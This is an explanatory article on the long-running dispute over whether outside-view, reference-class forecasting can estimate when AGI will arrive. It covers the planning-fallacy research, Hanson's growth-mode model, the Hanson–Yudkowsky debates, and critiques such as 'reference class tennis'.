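# The dispute over outside-view forecasts of when AGI will arrive

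## What outside and inside views are, and how they came to be applied to AGI

An outside view is a forecast based on the statistics of similar past cases, setting aside the details of the present one. An inside view is a forecast based on those details, including how the parts of the case work. For a kitchen renovation, an outside view would be based on how long other people's renovations took, and an inside view on the builder's week-by-week schedule. The two forecasts often differ widely. Psychologists drew the distinction to explain why people finish their own projects later than they expect, and planners of railways and other public works then based a forecasting method on it.

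Since at least 2005, people have also argued about whether the outside view applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters have no record of past AGIs to consult. Some think the history of other technologies, and of other confident predictions, still puts useful limits on when AGI is likely to arrive. Others think this history is of little use and that forecasters must reason about how AI progress happens. Both camps appeal to the same psychological research.

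### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. It is people's confident belief that their own project will go as planned, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. Kahneman and Tversky argued that it happens because planners concentrate on how they will do the task and neglect what they know about how long such tasks take.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this by asking psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5 days, and fewer than a third of the students met their own date. The students also estimated when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These estimates averaged 48.6 days, and more than half the students missed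 their own worst-case date.

The students' estimates were too early overall, but they correlated with the actual completion times at 0.77, so a student who expected to need longer than the others usually did.

Buehler and colleagues had another group of students talk aloud as they estimated when they would finish a school assignment. Plans for the work made up 71% of the thoughts they voiced, past experience with such work about 7%, and possible problems 3%.

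Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, described several later experiments by the same psychologists in a 2007 blog post, *Planning Fallacy*. In one, students gave the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish a project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, and only 45% by their 99% date. In another, the researchers asked some people to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. These people expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so detailed planning made the forecasts less accurate without changing when people finished. In a cross-cultural study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers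 asked when they had usually finished such work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline.

Recalling when you finished last time is not always enough to correct a forecast, although the essay result makes it look that way. In an experiment in the 1994 paper, Buehler and colleagues set 123 students a computer assignment of about an hour, due in one or two weeks. A control group expected to take 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Students who first recalled how past assignments had gone were still too optimistic. Only a group who also had to work out how the past might repeat itself in this assignment lost the bias, predicting 7.0 days on average and taking 7.0. Their individual forecasts were no more accurate, missing by an average of 1.9 days against 1.8 in the control group, but the errors now fell on both sides and cancelled out in the group average.

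These students remembered typically finishing about one day before a deadline. They would have been far too pessimistic if they had used that figure as their forecast, since most of them finished this assignment with more time to spare. In the paper's last study, people who predicted when somebody else would finish made more use of past experience, and their predictions were also too late. The experiments therefore support the claim that attention to past cases can remove a consistent bias towards optimism. They give less support to the idea that past cases should replace all other evidence, or that they make any single forecast precise.

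### The 1993 definition

The terms in their present form come from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), a paper on how people in organisations take risks. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They defined an outside view as one that "focuses on the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar" to the present one in the respects that matter, without trying to predict in detail how the project will unfold.

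Their main illustration was one of Kahneman's own failures, which Yudkowsky reprinted in another 2007 post, *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, he asked each member to write down how many more months they would need to complete a draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to think of other teams that had reached the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% of them had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. Kahneman asked whether their own team was better in any way. The expert could think of nothing, and rated the team slightly below average in resources and potential. The group carried on and finished about eight years later.

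The story is so persuasive because the expert already had both forecasts in his head, but didn't connect what he knew about other teams with his own until somebody asked. Still, it is one case, and an unusually convenient one, because the expert could list comparable teams from memory and no one present doubted that they were the right comparison.

### Forecasting from a reference class

Later work turned the outside view into a procedure. *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf 2020) sets out three steps, following the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. The forecaster chooses a reference class, which is the set of past cases whose frequencies or durations the forecast will use, then establishes the distribution of outcomes in that class, and then compares the present case with that distribution. In practice, forecasters often also adjust for what they know about the present case.

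Take the kitchen again, with invented numbers. The builder promises six weeks.

1. *Choose a class.* The owner asks around and finds ten kitchens of similar size that local firms have renovated. The class has to be broad enough for its statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the cases to be comparable. Ten kitchens is thin, but all the renovations in the country would include palaces.
2. *Read off the distribution.* The ten jobs took 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 15 and 20 weeks. The median, the value with half the cases below it and half above, is nine and a half weeks.
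3. *Place the case in it.* If nothing marks this kitchen out, nine and a half weeks is a sensible central guess. Only one job in ten finished within six weeks, so the builder's promise has about a 10% chance of coming true.
4. *Adjust.* Suppose that the three slowest jobs all involved moving the plumbing, and that this one does not. The remaining seven have a median of eight weeks, and the owner can reasonably move towards that. "Our builder seems very organised" is a poorer reason to adjust, since the other owners probably thought so too.

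The distribution in step 2 is a prior, meaning the probabilities a person assigns before considering the evidence specific to the case. Step 4 updates the prior on that evidence. The answer also depends heavily on step 1. Dropping three kitchens moved it by a week and a half, though in this case there were good reasons to drop them.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues first used the procedure on the costs of transport projects, where there is real data on the reference class. *The outside view*, an online textbook chapter on the method, reports from Flyvbjerg's database that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, an error the next rail planner can correct for. In 2005 the American Planning Association recommended adding the method to ordinary forecasting, especially for non-routine projects, in a passage quoted in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. Evidence from everyday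 life is more mixed. Friesdorf ran four studies of the method with 1,425 people, using their own academic, work and personal projects, and found less optimistic bias in three.

### Timelines, and why people tried the method on AGI

A forecast of AGI is normally a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. Someone might give a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070, and leave the last 20% for later dates or never. The median of this timeline is 2040, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. People often quote only the median, which doesn't show how the probability is spread across other dates. A second forecaster with the same median might give a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 instead of 10%, and would have much more reason to hurry. A prior here is the timeline a person would hold before looking at the particular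 AI systems of the day.

Anyone who predicts AGI by imagining the steps that lead to it is doing much what the thesis students did, and may make the same mistake. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, raised this worry in October 2005 in a message to a futurist mailing list, headed *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the particular process that would produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took.

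Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, found possible evidence of the same habit in surveys of AI researchers. When asked when human-level AI would arrive, respondents said in thirty or forty years. When asked how far their own subfields had come in the past twenty years, they mostly said five or ten percent of the remaining distance, with little sign of acceleration. At a steady pace, that implies a wait of roughly two to four centuries, so the two questions can lead to very different forecasts. However, the sample behind the second figure was small, and a steady pace is a large assumption to make about a technology.

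People also turned to outside views because there was no AGI to study, which some thought left comparison with other things as the only option. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) quotes an unnamed person who held that any attempt to understand the arrival of AGI must therefore use outside views. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought this was exactly backwards, because an outside view would work well if there were a long record of past AGIs, and there is none.

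### The Hanson–Yudkowsky exchanges

Yudkowsky answered Hanson's 2005 message within a day. "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive," he wrote, because no past situation resembled it closely enough. He said that analogies were not outside views, and that people tended to pick them after deciding on the result. Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo had not required such a close resemblance and had warned against excuses for treating a problem as unique. He thought inside views were so often bad that even a crude outside view was typically a big improvement.

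The argument became public in June 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky were both writing for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson published an outside view of the "singularity", which projected the next great jump in economic growth from the few earlier ones. Yudkowsky answered with *The Outside View's Domain*, an imaginary dialogue in which Plato argues that life follows death because waking follows sleep. Plato accuses anyone who points out a difference between death and sleep of taking the inside view. His opponent grants that forecasting from past cases works for writing textbooks and Christmas shopping, but denies that it works across processes with different internal causes. In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson objected that he had never offered his projection as the only outside view or the best one, and that inside and outside views are typically of roughly comparable value.

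Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at greater length that November, in posts they later collected as a book. Much of the debate was about how sudden the change would be and whether a single AI project could bring it about, with the date a side issue. The dispute over method still carried over, because each side needed a reason to expect one kind of future over another.

By early 2010 others had joined in. A *LessWrong* contributor called "taw" proposed dismissing the idea of a singularity because it belonged with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky responded that February with *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Hanson had compared advanced AI with the arrival of farming and industry, and taw had compared it with religious prophecy. Yudkowsky said he could just as well compare it with the origin of life. He called this "reference class tennis",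 in which each side insists on its own reference class and neither can show that it is the right one. In the comments, Hanson denied trying to end the discussion. He said he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments for years and saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum.

Most of the later positions come from these exchanges. Defenders of outside views hold that anyone whose model yields a confident date should temper that confidence in light of past cases. Their critics answer that AGI is not a repeated trial, so no class of past events can be strong evidence of when it will arrive. Some forecasters would rely mainly on a mechanism model, an explicit account of what causes AI progress, such as computing power and better algorithms. A related dispute is over modest epistemology, the view that one should mostly adopt the average opinion of peers or experts, which its opponents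 regard as false modesty. People also disagree over whether being very uncertain is itself a reason to expect AGI later. Kokotajlo would drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view", which have picked up many looser meanings since 1993, and have people name the method they are using.

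## The case for outside views as a check on confident models

People who have worked out in detail how AGI will arrive usually find their own account convincing. Defenders of outside views answer that people in many fields have felt just as sure of detailed arguments that turned out to be wrong. Most defenders want forecasters to keep their models but trust them only as far as the record of similar reasoning allows. Robin Hanson set out the psychological side of this case in blog posts in 2007 and 2008. He had also made a bold outside-view forecast of his own.

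### Why a convincing argument can be weak evidence

In *Beware the Inside View* (July 2007), Hanson described doing a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times he felt sure that he had tried a piece in every possible place, and was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing or came from another puzzle. He decided that so many wrong pieces were unlikely and kept going. In the end, one piece was missing. He remembered the same thing from learning to program, when he would check his code, find no errors and suspect the computer, although the fault was almost always his. In both cases, the rate at which such checks miss something was better evidence than his feeling that he had checked everything.

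The post also quotes a finding from Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 paper that people who say they are 99% sure of an answer are typically right only about 80% of the time. Yet when researchers ask them afterwards how many questions they got right, their estimates show no sign of overconfidence. So they can judge their overall accuracy reasonably well, but they don't apply that judgement to single answers.

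Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, cites a similar experiment from 1960, in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it wrong one time in five. He points out that even leading experts don't yet understand AI or the brain well, and that any reasonable probability must allow for this. The warning applies equally to somebody who is sure that AGI is five years away and to somebody who is sure it is centuries away.

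In *Outside View of Singularity*, from June 2008, Hanson wrote that people usually keep relying on inside views after a warning, partly because detailed reasoning shows off what they know. They say the present case is exceptional, as investors did when they said the old rules no longer applied to internet companies. He predicted that people would make the same excuse for the singularity, and recommended "a wary open mind" towards it.

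The excuse is sometimes true, though. Hanson's 2007 post quotes Kahneman and Lovallo themselves calling the outside view a conservative approach that does well with common events but fails to predict extreme and exceptional ones. Almost anyone would call AGI an extreme event. The overconfidence experiments are therefore a good reason to distrust a probability of 99%, but we can't tell from them whether the correction should move the date earlier or later.

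A calculation with invented numbers shows how the check can work. A forecaster's model gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2035, but the forecaster thinks that models of this kind are basically sound only 60% of the time and would fall back on a 20% chance if this one were unsound. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. If the model instead gave a 2% chance, the overall probability would be about 9%, so the same check can also raise a very low estimate.

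Hanson thinks that arguments about AGI need an outside-view check more than most, because they are long and depend on little-tested concepts. In the comments under *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he said that outside views use surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views use concepts about a thing's inner workings and need longer chains of inference. He suggested looking at how well past reasoning with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had worked.

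Long chains of reasoning are weaker than they look because the doubts about each step compound. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is about 35%, even though every step looks solid when the forecaster checks it. If one step fails, the conclusion can still be true, since there may be other routes to AGI, but the argument no longer supports the date derived from it.

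Another of Hanson's 2008 posts, reprinted in *Our Thinking*, draws on psychological research about how people think of distant events. In one study, students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to take place further in the future. Hanson concluded that people who think about distant futures are too confident and rely too much on trends, theories and loose abstractions. His own forecast relies on trends, so the warning applies to it too.

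### The record of AI predictions

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and their record is more direct evidence than spelling tests and jigsaws. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

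The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years, but many predictors placed AI a similar number of years ahead of their own time. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

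They thought poor performance was to be expected. Experts tend to do well on tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, and someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in thirty years gets no feedback for most of a career.

One of Armstrong and Sotala's main findings, that expert predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that they had misread a column in their own spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction was based on expert authority, but they took it to record whether the predictor was an expert. As a result, several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

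Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists and 27% for other AI researchers. For people outside these groups the figure was 13%, and half of their predictions were more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. After the correction, predictions still cluster in the 10 to 25 year range, at least in the three groups closest to the subject, but the claim that expertise makes no difference no longer holds.

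The failures also prove less than they seem to. AGI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction in the database had either failed or was still open. The same is true of predictions about any technology that doesn't work yet. A guess in 2012 that AGI was 16 to 25 years away meant a date between 2028 and 2037. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gave a median of 2034 in a 2026 post, *My AI Opinions*, for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If he is right, the usual guess will have been wrong in 1960 and 1980 but about right in 2012.

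The record of AI forecasts is better evidence against narrow timelines than against early ones. People who disagree by fifty years can't all have good grounds for being sure. Armstrong and Sotala similarly recommended greatly increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline.

### Hanson's growth-mode forecast

Hanson's own outside view began with the history of the world economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) uses 54 estimates of world output reaching back to two million BC. The early figures come from population estimates, because for most of history people lived near subsistence and total output rose and fell with their numbers. Hanson described this history as a few long periods of steady growth, which he called growth modes, each far faster than the one before. He also included an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains.

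The table gives his doubling times. The last two columns show how much faster each mode grew than the one before it, and how long the economy would take to double if its growth now sped up by the same factor from the present doubling time of 15 years.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time after a jump of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
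| Human hunters | 230,000 years | about 148 times | about 5 weeks |
| Farming | 860 years | about 267 times | about 3 weeks |
| Industry | 15 years | about 57 times | about 3 months |

These results range from three weeks to three months. But Yudkowsky summarized the forecast as one to two weeks in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. In 2008, Hanson gave a week to a month, both on his blog and in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The shorter times come from a second version of the model, which Hanson preferred.

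In the first version, world output is the sum of the separate modes. To make it fit, Hanson needed an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to identify. The second version has no extra mode and combines an old economy *x* with a new economy *y* by the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A larger *a* makes the switch from the old economy to the new one sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very slow.

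The best fit had an *a* of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. In this fit, the industrial transition is so slow that the world is still in the middle of it, and the economy will double every 6.3 years once it ends. The fitted doubling times are 34 million, 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, so growth speeds up by factors of about 152, 246 and 144. Dividing 6.3 years by each factor gives Hanson's figures of roughly 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

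The precision Hanson remarked on depends on which version is used. If the 58-year mode is counted, the first version gives a next doubling time of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past jump repeats. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, so the same 54 estimates are compatible with an economy that doubles in nine days and with one that doubles in four years. The 6.3-year figure also implies growth of more than 11% a year after the transition, and there is little sign of growth moving toward that rate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes growth as roughly constant since 1900, though it adds that 120 steady years are too few to rule out another acceleration.

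Hanson estimated the date of the next jump by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. His IEEE Spectrum article lists nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, so the next transition is already overdue if the eras are alike. Brain size doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry also lasts 16 doublings, the next transition comes by about 2075. That date seems to depend on growth speeding up as well, because six more doublings at 15 years each would take until about 2098. In the original paper, similar reasoning gave dates from 1963 to 2162, depending on the version of the model and which past era he used as the guide.

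Hanson also tested both versions using only data up to 1900. The first predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The second predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition 40 years later than it did with the full data. Hanson concluded that the method is less reliable for timing than for growth rates, which matters for anyone using it to forecast a timeline. The test was easier than forecasting the next growth mode, because industrial growth was already visible in the data by 1900 and the next mode is not visible now.

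A famous warning about curves of this kind dates from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed, and later models had to allow for the slowdown. Hanson, who knew of this work, fitted a similar curve to his own data and got an average error of 10%, compared with 1.8% for a sum of steady growth modes.

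Hanson's confidence varied. In the 2000 revision, he found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century, if one accepted the model and the next transition resembled earlier ones. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within that time. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, he still thought it would be crazy to ignore whatever patterns one can find at the largest scales.

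A commenter on the LessWrong post *Phase Transitions and AGI* observed that even if the model is right, there is extremely little information about the time between transitions. Armstrong and Sotala discussed a different test, which asks whether the model would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. For example, if the Industrial Revolution needed Protestantism, and Protestantism was a fluke, then the revolution's date was a fluke too, and a model that treats the date as regular must be wrong. They didn't endorse that reading of history, but they argued that Hanson's model conflicts with many plausible ideas about how societies develop, while Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, seemed to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe.

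The growth figures contain nothing about AI, so Hanson needed a separate argument to connect the two. In IEEE Spectrum he reasoned that an improvement to one small sector could not speed up the whole economy so much. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of American output. Wages, however, took about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so machines that could replace human workers would affect almost everything. He guessed that such machines would be simulations of scanned human brains. This causal argument about the particular case is an inside view, and it gave him a reason to think that AGI would be involved in a transition whose date and speed he had estimated from past ones.

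### Beliefs in a coming new world

Hanson's forecast shows that taking an outside view doesn't have to mean expecting little change. Taw, the LessWrong contributor who joined the dispute in early 2010, used the same general method but reached an estimate close to zero.

Besides the class of failed beliefs in a coming new world, taw considered the narrower class of predictions that depend on technology nobody is close to having, and thought that very few of these, if any, had succeeded. Taw concluded that anyone who trusted outside views should either give the singularity a very low probability or find a convincing class in which such things are likely, and doubted that anyone would find one.

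The argument is right that a great many people have been certain their own generation would see the world transformed, and that their certainty was no evidence that it would. Someone who feels the same certainty about AGI ought to be able to explain why this case is different.

As an estimate, taw's argument is much weaker. Taw gave no count of cases, and even a long run of failures doesn't justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so 100 failures in 100 cases give the next case a 1 in 102 chance of success. The zero also depends on what counts as a new world. Commenters replied that the Industrial Revolution had brought one, and that somebody applying taw's reference class in 1700 would have dismissed it. Hanson counts the same revolution among the main cases in his forecast. Yudkowsky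 called this kind of clash between reference classes "reference class tennis".

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known recent argument of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. The comparison still allows AI to be important, since electricity changed nearly everything. But they reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that may soon become superintelligent. They offer their own view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat AI.

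Their prediction relies on how earlier technologies spread. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan separates several stages. Methods, such as large language models, come first, followed by products built on them, such as an AI code editor. Early users then try the products, and people adapt their behaviour to the technology only later. A laboratory can make rapid progress at the first stage while the later ones take much longer. Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. A course page at Aalborg University summarises the expected effects as unfolding gradually over decades.

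Prospect, a British magazine, gives a medical example that fits this account. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. The case is good evidence that a profession can adopt AI widely and keep growing, but weaker evidence about how capable AI will become, because a hospital may keep hiring for reasons that have little to do with how well software reads a scan.

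Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the thesis in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Interest in their essay had jumped after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model that disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was a strange reason to adopt their view, and wondered how good people's evidence had been if one product update could change their minds about the whole course of AI. The same reasoning would count against abandoning their view because one model was unexpectedly good. They also described the two sides as worldviews that can seem true by definition to the people who hold them. That makes it hard to say what evidence would settle the dispute. It was still active in May 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson called it the fundamental question beneath the AI debate in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

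Critics mainly reply that AI differs from electricity in ways that affect how fast it spreads. The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the comparison understates how much superintelligent AI may change. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander argues more specifically that companies are slow to adopt computers because they have to find IT staff, security experts and specialist software. A sufficiently capable AI could do this work itself, and could even plan employee training.

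Alexander bases this argument partly on a past case, the personal computer, which by his account took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. He says AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, including the revenue of the companies that sell it. His median estimate is therefore 10 years between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them, with a 25% chance that the gap is under three years. He considers regulation the strongest reason to expect a longer delay. His median is only four years from the same starting point to AI that clearly surpasses the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. On these numbers, superhuman AI would probably arrive while businesses were still adopting the earlier kind.

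Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after AGI. The history of electricity or computers could be an excellent guide to how slowly offices and hospitals change and still be of little use in predicting when a laboratory will build a system that can do their work. Alexander nevertheless gives a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045 or never. He attributes part of this to what he calls the outside view, meaning that smart people such as Narayanan and Kapoor seem to think a date that late is possible. This is deference to other people's judgement, and it would be a reason for doubt however quickly past technologies had spread.

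## The objection that AGI is not a repeated trial

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection to outside views of AGI is that they only work when much the same process produces the past events and the new one, and nobody has shown this for AGI. In his 2005 message to Robin Hanson, he said that an outside view needs cases that are nearly independent and come from a single statistical distribution. He later stated this less strictly, using the analogy of a barrel.

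### Homework and the barrel

Yudkowsky's 2010 post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts with invented homework records. In more than 150 cases, students predicted how many days before the deadline they would finish, then finished much closer to it. In another 121 cases, picturing the details of the work made students more optimistic. A new student planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early, and now expects to finish the next one 8 days early. Yudkowsky would predict one day early, and would offer a bet if the student insisted that this time was different.

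He draws two conclusions here, from different evidence. The finishing dates are his grounds for predicting when the student will finish. The 121 cases are his grounds for ignoring the student's reasons, since thinking about such reasons tends to make the forecast worse. He considers both conclusions safe because the next assignment is like another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The comparison depends on five conditions, and AGI does badly on all of them:

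1. There are many past cases. Homework easily supplies hundreds. There are no past AGIs, and the substitutes are few: Hanson's history of growth has four entries.
2. The new case is no more unlike the old ones than they are unlike each other. One more assignment passes this test. AGI would differ from the spread of farming in almost every respect.
3. Similar forces produce the outcome each time. Students put off work for much the same reasons every month. Whether the forces behind farming or electricity resemble those behind AI is exactly what the two sides disagree about.
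4. The forecaster selects the old cases and the new one by the same rule. A teacher can take every assignment in a course. Someone forecasting AGI has to decide what to compare it with, and usually has an opinion about AGI already.
5. Experiments show that thinking about the details makes this kind of forecast worse. Psychologists have found this for essays and Christmas shopping. A similar experiment on technologies that don't exist yet would take decades.

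The second condition may be less of a problem for Hanson than it seems, because animal brains, hunting, farming and industry are so unlike each other that AGI may be no more unusual than the others. A class with such different members normally gives a forecast with a very wide range, unless some regularity holds despite the differences. Hanson thinks there is such a regularity in growth rates. Yudkowsky found this argument interesting but didn't accept it, because the differences seemed too large.

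He objected more strongly to Hanson's warning against adjusting the estimate with inside views. That warning was based on studies of things like homework. The growth history can't support it, because it contains no forecasts. Someone could therefore accept Hanson's growth figures and still have good reason to ask how AI works before settling on an estimate.

One commenter thought Yudkowsky was caricaturing the evidence by concentrating on homework. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had studied experts on politics and foreign affairs and found that simple statistical models generally beat them. Experts who relied on one coherent ideology did particularly badly. Another participant pointed to similar research in medicine, where the simple models used the doctors' own judgements about each part of a case as inputs. That research supports combining judgements by formula but doesn't justify ignoring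 the details of a case. Tetlock's work extends the evidence well beyond homework, although only to questions that experts face often enough for someone to score their answers.

Real homework is also a less tidy barrel than Yudkowsky's invented one, as the 1994 computer assignment showed.

### How much a short record can show

The first condition, a large number of cases, matters more than people tend to expect. Suppose a pattern has held in all *n* past cases. If it fails at a rate *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

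*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 157 cases and no exceptions, the upper bound on the exception rate is about 2%, so someone who had watched 157 students in a row finish later than they planned could be fairly sure that exceptions were rare. Hanson's list has four growth modes, and with four cases the bound is about 53%, so a pattern that has held every time might still fail more often than not. Four modes give only three jumps from one mode to the next, and with three cases the bound is 63%. It takes 59 cases to bring the bound below 5%.

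These figures still depend on the assumption that the next case is like the earlier ones. A commenter on the 2010 post added this assumption to the algebra. An outside view supports its range of outcomes only to the extent that the new case belongs with the old ones. If there is a 30% chance that it doesn't, the past cases provide no evidence about what would happen in that 30%.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that AGI belongs with the past cases, and has no idea what will happen if it doesn't. If we treat the bounds above as failure rates, the chance that the pattern fails could be as high as 51% after 157 successes (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1) and 76% after four. Even an endless run of successes would only lower this upper limit to 50%. When similarity is this doubtful, a better argument about whether AGI belongs in the class would help the forecaster more than another hundred cases.

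The same commenter warned against counting how many members of a class fit the pattern and using that fraction as the chance that the new case will fit. This would be correct if the new case were picked at random from the class, but a forecaster who builds the class around AGI hasn't picked AGI at random.

### Reference class tennis

In November 2009, Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis" in a comment on taw's post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. He suspected that people often reach a judgement by intuition and then, when they have to explain it, point to whatever cases seem similar to them. In 2010 he illustrated the problem for advanced AI with three reference classes.

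| Reference class | Proposed by | Past members | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | taw | Prophecies, all of which failed by taw's account | Nothing of the kind will happen |
| Jumps to faster growth | Hanson | Animal brains, hunting, farming, industry | The whole economy starts doubling within weeks |
| Changes in how design happens | Yudkowsky | The origin of life, the beginning of human design | Anyone who expects more of the same will look far too cautious |

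No one can check beforehand which past event AI will resemble, although the comparison will sound obvious afterwards. If one AI project suddenly races ahead of the world, people will be able to say that AI was like the origin of life and unlike farming. If the whole economy speeds up together, they will say that it was like farming. If little happens, they will compare the excitement to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel.

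Yudkowsky's reference class is the least useful of the three for a timeline, because its only two members are billions of years apart. He didn't rely on it, and said he would mostly decline to reason by analogy.

Bongo, a commenter on taw's post, illustrated the problem with the example of meeting a bear. A bear is a land mammal, and most land mammals are not dangerous, but it is also a predatory carnivore, and Bongo said most of those are dangerous. Taw replied that the vast majority of carnivorous predators are tiny creatures such as insects, and suggested "animals bigger than me" as a more worrying class. Someone else pointed out that the hippopotamus, which eats plants, is among the most dangerous mammals in Africa.

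AGI has no record of its own, so forecasters have to rely on records of broader classes. This is like judging the danger of a bear from the records of land mammals or predatory carnivores. With an actual bear, people don't need to choose between those classes, because they know what bears have done to other people.

The choice of reference class is sometimes easy. One commenter on the 2010 post gave the example of face-recognition software that compares a new photograph with stored ones. If the new face falls in the middle of a cluster of pictures of Jack, the software can safely identify it as Jack. If it is equally close to Susan, Laura and Katherine, it is better to get more pictures or use another method. Kahneman's textbook team had an easy choice, since everyone agreed that other curriculum teams were the right comparison. AGI is more like the second face, because several reference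 classes fit it about equally well.

### The philosophers' version of the problem

The logician John Venn discussed this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In one of his examples, nine out of ten Englishmen are worse off for a stay in Madeira, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis are better off for one. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so the two proportions support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

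Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who defined probabilities as frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For Smith, this would be Englishmen with tuberculosis who had gone to Madeira, if there were enough of them. A reader of taw's post similarly suggested taking the overlap of competing classes, which works well for bears. But the overlap always has fewer members than the classes that went into it, and eventually there are too few cases for reliable statistics. The narrowest class that includes AGI contains only AGI, which has no past cases.

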